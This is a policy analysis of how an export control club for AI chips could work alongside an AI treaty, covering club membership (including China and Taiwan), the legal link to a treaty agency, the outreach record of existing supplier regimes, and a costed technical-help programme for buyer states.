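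In *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), Wolf and Weinstein propose that close allies form a fifth export control club to work alongside the existing four, which they argue cannot reform while Russia has a veto. Wolf is a trade lawyer who used to run US export controls, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. Critics told them that officials were too busy, that the club's scope was unclear, and that China would retaliate against its members. They reply that legislatures should pay for more staff and that the allies should agree on a common vision, but they concede the risk of retaliation.

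Their proposal would make agreement easier, but partly by widening the club's purpose. Members could use export controls to pursue "strategic security objectives", not only to restrict items that are dangerous in themselves. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document says that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A club directed against a rival could still work beside an AI treaty if the rival stayed out of the treaty, but if the rival joined and passed its inspections, the club's purpose would conflict directly with the access clause.

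Like-minded members do not always act quickly either. Brockmann notes that some observers expected more from the Australia Group because its members agree on so much, yet it has made no major reform in ten years. A small club also leaves more sellers outside. Even if it lists a new chip promptly, an outside supplier may take the order, whereas a broad club with a veto may never list the chip at all.

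### The suppliers a chip club needs

*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, names the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the places besides the United States that a chip club could not do without. Germany makes no leading AI chips, but its companies supply the mirrors and lasers in the Dutch lithography machines.

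CSIS also found that most of these governments have the legal power to control chips and chip-making tools that the four clubs have not listed. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under an EU provision that lets member states protect public security, and Japan used a 1949 law to require licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. But the EU cannot order its members to control semiconductors, so the Dutch and German governments would each have to make the commitment.

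The allies have much less power than the United States to single out a country or a company. None has a real equivalent of the American rule that reaches goods made abroad with American technology. This suggests that a club with one published list for all destinations would suit their laws better than a copy of the American system and be easier to reconcile with a treaty.

Taiwan is the hardest case because its status is disputed, but an informal club has some freedom over whom it admits. The Australia Group already gives a full vote to the European Union, which is not a state, and the group's officials held outreach meetings in Taipei in 2014 and 2016. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a description an AI club could borrow. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan although Taiwan is not a member, so an AI agency could probably find a way to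 inspect data centres there.

Taiwan could instead become an adherent, which would annoy Beijing less, but then the government that licenses the largest chip factory would have no vote on what the factory may export. CSIS describes Taiwan as a partial exception among America's partners because it already has some controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole. Taiwan might see no reason to accept a lesser status than the members while doing what they want.

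Members would also have to consider how China would react to Taiwan's presence. China downgraded its diplomatic relations with Lithuania in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan. According to SIPRI, it has also used its controls on critical minerals to punish Japan for statements about a possible conflict over the island. Chip makers need some of those minerals.

### Should China be a member?

China could undermine a chip club from outside if it had enough chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US export control chief, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. He had an interest in showing that American controls worked, and output has probably grown since. The reported stockpile of Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong is three times Kessler's estimate.

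China has exported few AI chips, and buyers have been nervous about them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips, and her office soon withdrew the statement. A country the club had refused might be less hesitant. A few thousand Chinese chips would be enough for the island, which needs only two thousand H100s or somewhat more of a weaker chip.

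China is also offering a different kind of institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and warned against leaving AI to a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. Both described the organisation as a way to promote cooperation and shared development. If it also supplied compute, states refused by the club could turn to it, though they might then depend on Beijing as others depend on Washington.

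The case for including China is that the club's rules would then cover the most likely alternative seller. China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004. Members of the other three clubs left its applications pending because of concerns about its proliferation record, and China gradually lost interest. SIPRI suggests reviewing those applications because membership might encourage China to bring its controls back towards the agreed lists, but accepts that this would be very difficult now.

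The first argument against admitting China is that it could veto the club's control list. American officials want to keep the best chips from China, and no Chinese government would agree to a list designed for that purpose. Members also warn one another about suspicious buyers. If Japan refused an order from a front company for the Chinese army, Beijing would receive the refusal notice, and the army would learn which of its fronts had been discovered.

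The nuclear precedent offers a compromise. The Zangger Committee handles a narrow task under the nuclear treaty, and suppliers do their other business elsewhere. China could sit on a similar committee that defined which chips the AI treaty covers, while the United States and its allies exchanged intelligence in a smaller group. By joining, China would agree to sell listed chips only to inspected data centres, which it might accept if the same rule bound Nvidia.

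The committee would need protection against deadlock. CSIS reports that adding an item to the Wassenaar lists can take up to three years even when things go well. The members could agree once on a formula that resets the thresholds each year, so that no member could block an update alone.

This would not end the dispute over American controls on sales to China, because the smaller group could still refuse Chinese buyers. But it would at least keep the rules that serve one side separate from the rule that protects everyone, so other buyers could tell which kind had blocked their order.

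### Three ways to tie the club to the treaty

The club will never include everyone its rules affect, so the treaty's other parties need some way to influence those rules. For example, the treaty might let parties export "advanced AI chips" only to inspected data centres. If the club then decides that the phrase covers a processor used in hospital scanners, an island state outside the club cannot import scanners without first opening its hospitals to inspectors. How much influence the island has over that decision depends on the legal connection between the club and the treaty.

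If the club exists to interpret the treaty clause, as the Zangger Committee does, it has to defend its decision as a reading of that clause. The island can argue at a conference of the parties that nobody would call a scanner a data centre. Under general treaty law, an agreement among all the parties on what a clause means is taken into account when others interpret it, so a conference could correct the club. But the club's members could block the correction, as suppliers can at the nuclear review conferences. Even with a strong argument, the island couldn't force a change, and it might wait years for the next conference.

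A free-standing club that reports to the parties has even fewer obligations to the island. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes changes to its lists every year and, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presentation at the treaty's review conference, sends consolidated versions to the IAEA every three years. Its officials also answer questions at events beside the conference, and the Australia Group does the same at meetings on the weapons conventions. The island could use such a meeting to explain how the new rule was affecting its hospitals. The members might well listen, especially if a scanner manufacturer was also complaining. If they didn't, the island could not accuse them of misreading the treaty, because they would not have claimed to interpret it.

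No existing supplier club has agreed to follow all of a treaty body's findings. The Australia Group requires its members to be in good standing under the conventions, but the members judge compliance themselves. In an AI club with a binding link, members would promise to accept the agency's technical finding on whether the scanner's processor could do dangerous work, and to accept its certificate as proof that a buyer was complying. The island would vote for the agency's council, and a finding in the island's favour would change the exporters' decisions.

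The binding link also has drawbacks for buyers. When clubs leave each decision to the exporting government, a buyer that one supplier no longer trusts can sometimes persuade another. If every member had to follow the agency's findings, one adverse finding would cut the buyer off from all of them at once. Exporters could also leave if they thought the council too lenient, and a club that lost the United States or Taiwan would have few chips left to promise.

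A mixed arrangement seems more likely to last. The members could accept the agency's findings about a buyer's conduct and about whether a particular product falls under the treaty. They would keep control of the general thresholds and defend them at a yearly conference as an interpretation of the treaty. They would still need to exchange intelligence in private, but they could let a few buyer states, elected by the treaty's parties, watch the technical meetings. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already has the European Commission and the chair of the Zangger Committee as permanent observers. Observers from buyer states could have pointed out the problem with the scanners before the members voted.

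Washington would probably agree only to report, which would leave the other parties with one bargaining tool, the access they give to inspectors. The treaty could let a certified buyer suspend inspections beyond the basic ones if exporters repeatedly ignored the agency's findings in the buyer's favour. This would penalise suppliers for breaking the bargain, but the agency would know less about where the chips were, so drafters should limit suspensions to a few months and keep chip counts in force throughout.

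## Outreach and technical help for states outside the club

Most parties to an AI treaty would never attend the club's technical meetings, even as observers. They would deal with the club mainly through visits from its officials, published guidance and offers of help with their own export laws. Existing supplier clubs call this work outreach and have done it for years, so their record gives some idea of what it can achieve.

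### Visits, invitations and guidance

The Australia Group's chair and the head of its secretariat do most of its outreach. According to Brockmann, the group claimed in 2014 to engage with about 50 non-members a year, partly through Australian embassies, which brief governments on changes to the control lists. The group invited many governments from one region to its main regular events, the Australia Group Dialogues, where they heard presentations about its work and recent list changes and could ask questions.

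Brockmann's list of selected activities gives this record:

| Year | Form of outreach | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Visits | China, Colombia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand, Viet Nam |
| 2014 | Visits | India, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Taipei |
| 2015 | Visits | Kazakhstan, Thailand, Viet Nam |
| 2016 | Visits | Hong Kong, Taipei |
| 2017 | Dialogue in Buenos Aires | Latin American states |
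| 2018 | Dialogue in London | African states |
| 2019 | Dialogue in Malta | Middle Eastern states |
| 2023 | Session at a working meeting in Rome | Selected states, by invitation |
| 2024 | Session at a working meeting in Berlin | Selected states, by invitation |

The group resumed its large in-person meetings in 2022, after the pandemic, and has not reported a regional dialogue since. The list may leave out some visits, and the news section of the group's website had apparently gone several years without an update when Brockmann wrote in 2025. The change of format still matters because a regional dialogue can reach governments that have never thought about joining, while an invitation to Berlin probably goes to those that have already shown interest.

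Of the 14 governments the group visited between 2012 and 2016, India later joined and Kazakhstan became an adherent. Two is few if the aim was to recruit members, but some governments adopt the lists without making any declaration. Brockmann names Singapore and the Philippines as states whose export controls are already advanced enough for them to become adherents or apply for membership.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also sends its chairs abroad each year to meet applicants, suppliers outside the group and other interested governments. Until 2014 it occasionally held collective meetings for non-members, and Maletta and colleagues reported in 2025 that the group was trying to revive them.

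The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers outsiders more written help than the Australia Group does. Its 2026 presentation listed good-practice documents on subjects such as assurances between governments, compliance inside companies, goods in transit and transfers of know-how. Brockmann writes that countries receiving help with export controls regularly call such documents valuable. An AI club would need guidance on cloud computing early, because governments still differ on how export controls apply to software and technology stored or shared in the cloud.

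Since August 2014 the Australia Group has also had a standing offer to help states develop, review and maintain their export controls. It made the offer under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers cooperation. A state that accepts gets help with restricting trade, though it may have wanted equipment such as a fermenter. New export controls could make suppliers more willing to sell it that equipment, but the offer doesn't promise this.

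### How export controls became a duty for every state

Until 2004, a government outside the clubs could treat export controls as a private practice of the states that ran them. In 2004, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure in 2003 of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course, describes the resolution as the first to bind all UN members on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together.

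The resolution requires each state to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control exports and goods passing through its ports. It does not require states to copy a club's control list, but they need a list of the materials to control, and few ministries have the experts to write one. Most of the states that have introduced controls since the resolution have adapted the Australia Group's lists or adopted the European Union's, which combines the lists of all four main clubs.

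The clubs' rules therefore spread through a duty that outsiders could not easily refuse. The 15-member Security Council imposed it on all 191 states then in the UN. The resolution gave export controls a much firmer legal basis but did not let outsiders help write the lists. Brockmann finds that criticism of the clubs became quieter for some years afterwards.

Several governments offer help with meeting the duty. The European Union promotes the clubs' standards abroad through its Partner-to-Partner (P2P) programme, whose experts help partner governments draft laws, train licensing and customs officers, and explain the rules to companies. A partner that adopts the EU list has only one document to keep up with, but it also takes on controls for missiles and military electronics, even if its main concern was the safety of its virus laboratories.

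Outreach and training have had uneven results, and by 2022 more than half of all countries still lacked a comprehensive export control law with lists of dual-use goods. A legal duty and an offer of training are apparently not enough to get a government with a small civil service and more urgent problems to pass one.

Extending export-control duties to cover AI chips through a new UN Security Council resolution would need the consent of both the United States and China, which have vetoes. An AI treaty could instead require each party to license the re-export of any listed chips it imports. The treaty should also state who pays for the lawyers and customs training this would require.

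### Does adopting controls bring more trade?

In 2015, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chair counted 15 fully aligned outreach partners and reported that 79 UN members had nuclear control lists. The 79 probably included the group's 48 members, which would mean that 31 states outside the group, or about one in five, had lists. It is unclear how much outreach contributed, because Resolution 1540 and the prospect of joining the EU were pushing governments in the same direction. A state can also have a list that its customs officers never use.

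Outreach officials often tell governments that adopting controls will bring them more advanced trade. According to Maletta and colleagues, this is supported by a 2024 study of trade data by Pryor and Preble, which found a positive correlation between adopting export controls and taking part in trade in high-technology and dual-use goods, as both exporter and importer. Officials in states with new control systems have also said that this trade grew afterwards. Brockmann suggests this is because suppliers trust a country more when its law makes it harder to divert goods or re-export them without permission.

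Export controls could plausibly increase a country's high-technology trade, but the correlation could have other causes. Suppose a country attracts a chip-packaging plant in 2010 and passes an export control law in 2012 because the foreign owner asks for one. By 2015 its high-technology trade has tripled. In a comparison of countries with and without controls, this growth would look like an effect of the law, although the plant came first. Rising incomes or a trade agreement could also lead a country both to trade more and to write better laws. For a stronger test, researchers could compare countries that adopted controls with similar ones that adopted them a few years later, and check whether suppliers approved more licences, or approved them faster, after the change.

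An older study, Jones and Karreth's *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (2010), used a method closer to this. It examined trade in advanced technology products with the United States and the 15 pre-2004 EU members from the mid-1990s to 2008. It used fixed-effects regressions, which follow each country over time to account for lasting differences between countries, such as size and location. Jones and Karreth found no sign that adopting controls had reduced imports or exports of these products.

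Jones and Karreth's study is evidence against the fear that controls are bad for growth, but it does not show that they increase trade. The US State Department paid for the study because its outreach staff kept hearing that fear. The study covered countries with plentiful economic data, which probably left out many of the poorest. It also measured the effects of a country adopting its own controls, while excluded states complain mostly about the controls that other governments apply to them.

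Membership may bring larger gains. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, studied trade between 1965 and 2010 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance apart. They estimated that trade between members of the same export control club rose considerably compared with trade involving non-members, by about as much as economists find for preferential trade agreements. The effect varied by club.

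This result supports the excluded states' case at least as much as the clubs'. If belonging to a club is worth as much as a trade agreement, a state that cannot join misses a large benefit, even if it copies the clubs' control lists exactly. The estimate is relative, so it does not show whether trade with outsiders fell, stayed level or grew more slowly. Many countries joined the clubs in the 1990s while also opening their economies to the West, so some of the gain may have come from that opening.

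### Explaining rules and consulting on them

In these activities, club officials mostly explain rules that members have already agreed on. For example, in 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its control list entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. It lowered the range of outlet temperatures that the entry covers and added helium. Because the group published the change after its plenary meeting, a manufacturer in a non-member state could read the explanation and adjust its paperwork, but it was too late to point out that the new range covered a machine for medical gases.

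Consultation happens while members can still change a rule, and the club has to answer the comments it receives. Companies in member states already have a similar opportunity. Brockmann says members of the Australia Group can use its technical discussions to gather views from their own scientists and companies before agreeing on controls. A German equipment maker can therefore raise a problem with its government, which has a vote, but a Kenyan hospital that buys the equipment has no comparable route.

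*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes one approach to trade controls as "suppliers against seekers", in which states with a dangerous technology decide among themselves what is safe to sell. Under another approach, cooperative management, all relevant stakeholders agree on the terms of trade. Consultation lies between the two, because buyers get a hearing but club members can still outvote or ignore them.

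Outreach helps governments that don't know the rules or lack the staff to apply them, but it does little for those that understand the rules and object to having had no part in making them. In 2000 the Non-Aligned Movement's ministerial conference, which Jones and Karreth quote, asked for control arrangements to be "transparent and open to participation by all States". China's General Assembly resolution repeated that request almost word for word in 2022. Diplomats often copy old texts, so the repeated wording alone doesn't prove that outreach changed no one's mind.

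Knowing a supplier club's rules, and even applying them, did not stop some governments from objecting. The Australia Group visited Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand between 2012 and 2015, and all four voted for the 2024 resolution on peaceful uses. So did Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which all adhere to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Governments had several reasons for their votes, including their relations with China.

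China's 2024 paper on the subject says that developing countries should have a right to take part in "the relevant rule-making". Consultation would meet part of that demand. A club could show that its consultation was sincere by publishing how many drafts it had changed after comments from outsiders. If it had changed none after five years, excluded states would be right to say that the consultation was only outreach and gave them no part in making the rules.

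### A programme for AI chips and models

An AI club could begin with advance notice, which costs little and can start before the club has listed any items. The club would give every treaty party the two months' notice suggested earlier for adherents, and would share its draft thresholds with them at the same time as with chip companies. It could also hold a session in each region and pay the delegates' fares, so that governments would not have to send people to London or Berlin to discuss their own imports. Small states with the same problem could send joint comments, which would be harder to ignore than comments from a single state.

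Notice would also give buyers time to stockpile. If the club announced in January that it would add a chip to its control list in April, smugglers would buy it in the meantime. The club could require licences for large orders of that chip from the day it published the draft change, and drop the requirement if members abandoned the change. Small orders covered by the exemption for registered sites would not need a licence.

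Help with law and customs would come next. A country that makes no chips needs only a short law, not the whole EU list. The law should require a licence to re-export listed chips, set penalties for violations, and create a register of serial numbers. Drafters should put the technical thresholds in an annex that a minister can update, so that parliament doesn't have to vote every time the club changes them. Customs officers would learn to check chips' serial numbers against the register. Several small states could share one licensing office, since a country that receives two chip shipments a year doesn't have enough work for a full-time specialist.

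Experts would then help secure the data centres. They would check who can enter the building, how staff log in remotely, how the operator screens its customers, and whether an intruder could copy model weights unnoticed, and then help fix the worst problems. This would protect the exporter from theft and the local hospitals from losing their patients' data.

No existing programme provides a price for all this, so these figures are rough. They assume that an expert costs $200,000 a year, including travel. The notice service might need six staff, plus four regional sessions with 40 delegates, whose travel would cost $3,000 each. Legal and customs help might take 18 months of expert time per country, which would cost $300,000, plus $200,000 for software and translation. A security review and repairs might cost $1 million per site.

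| Work in one year | Assumed scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and comments | All treaty parties | $1.7 million |
| Licensing law and customs | 20 countries | $10 million |
| Data centre security | 20 sites | $20 million |
| Total | | $31.7 million |

Over five years the programme would reach 100 countries and 100 sites for about $160 million, roughly a twentieth of the first pledges Guterres wants for his Global Fund. At $20,000 a chip, the imaginary island's 2,000 GPUs would cost $40 million, and securing the site would add 2.5 per cent to that. The real cost could easily be double, because trained officials leave for better jobs and their successors need training.

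Exporting governments should pay fixed contributions to the fund for technical help, and the treaty's agency could then choose which countries to help. A fee on each sale would be easier to collect, but whoever received it would gain from approving more licences, as with the tariff on H200s. If each exporter ran its own programme, the experts inspecting a data centre's locks would work for the government deciding its licence, and might pass on what they saw.

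The last part of the programme is a route from good practice to easier supply, which existing clubs have never spelled out for outsiders. A country that had passed the law, kept accurate registers for a year and fixed the main security problems would qualify for published advantages:

- one licence for a whole year's orders instead of one per shipment;
- a decision within 10 days instead of 30;
- spare parts and replacement chips without a separate licence.

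The agency would check whether a country had completed the steps, using the same published criteria for every country, so no exporter could reserve the advantages for its allies. A country would lose these advantages if its registers became unreliable, but would keep its ordinary rights under the treaty.

The island could immediately install its exempt chips and apply for the rest under the ordinary procedure. It could pass its law and train its customs officers in the first year, then improve the site's security in the second. In the third year, it could order newer chips under an annual licence. Its hospitals could receive their first chips before the programme was finished.

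### When help becomes pressure

A critic could call this programme a form of pressure, because the club writes the rules, offers to help other countries adopt them, and gives easier access to those that agree. A government that needs chips may feel it has no real choice. The help also serves the exporters, who want customs officers everywhere to stop chips from reaching their rivals. Outreach has rarely been free of such incentives. For example, two of the Australia Group's three adherents are candidates for EU membership.

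Whether the club's offer of help with export laws is fair depends mostly on what happens to a country that declines it. Suppose a second island accepts the treaty's inspectors but writes its own export law without the club's help. The programme has taken nothing away from the island if it still gets a decision on its applications within 30 days, based on the published criteria. But if those applications stall until it adopts the club's text, the help has become a condition of supply. A defender could answer that an AI treaty makes access depend on good behaviour in any case, and that a government is free to turn down the help. But the treaty's parties never approved this condition, and the island could not refuse the club's text without holding up its own applications.

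A fast track could also put pressure on the countries outside it without anyone intending it. Suppose a licensing office can decide 100 applications a week and receives 110. Of these, 80 come from countries on the fast track and 30 from others. If staff always take the fast-track cases first, they will decide only 20 of the other 30 each week. After six months the ordinary queue will hold 260 applications, which is 13 weeks of work at that pace. Without the fast track, the same backlog would delay everyone by less than three weeks. The club should therefore suspend the fast track whenever the ordinary queue exceeds 30 days, and publish the waiting times for both.

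Exporters may reasonably want to look more closely at orders from a country without a working customs service, because chips are more likely to disappear there. But inspectors would count the chips at the registered site, which addresses much of that risk, and a government that objects to the club's text may still have good customs officers. An exporter that wants a longer check should have to point to a specific weakness, such as missing import records, and say what would correct it.

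The programme should offer a draft law limited to the items in the AI treaty and add controls on other goods only if the government requests them. If experts arrived with a draft that covered every item on the EU list, a government that had asked for help with AI chips would have to accept controls on goods that the treaty doesn't mention. The programme should also commit its funds for several years at a time. Otherwise a donor that disliked a country's vote at the UN could withdraw the security experts halfway through their work, leaving a data centre without the repairs it needed to qualify for easier supply.
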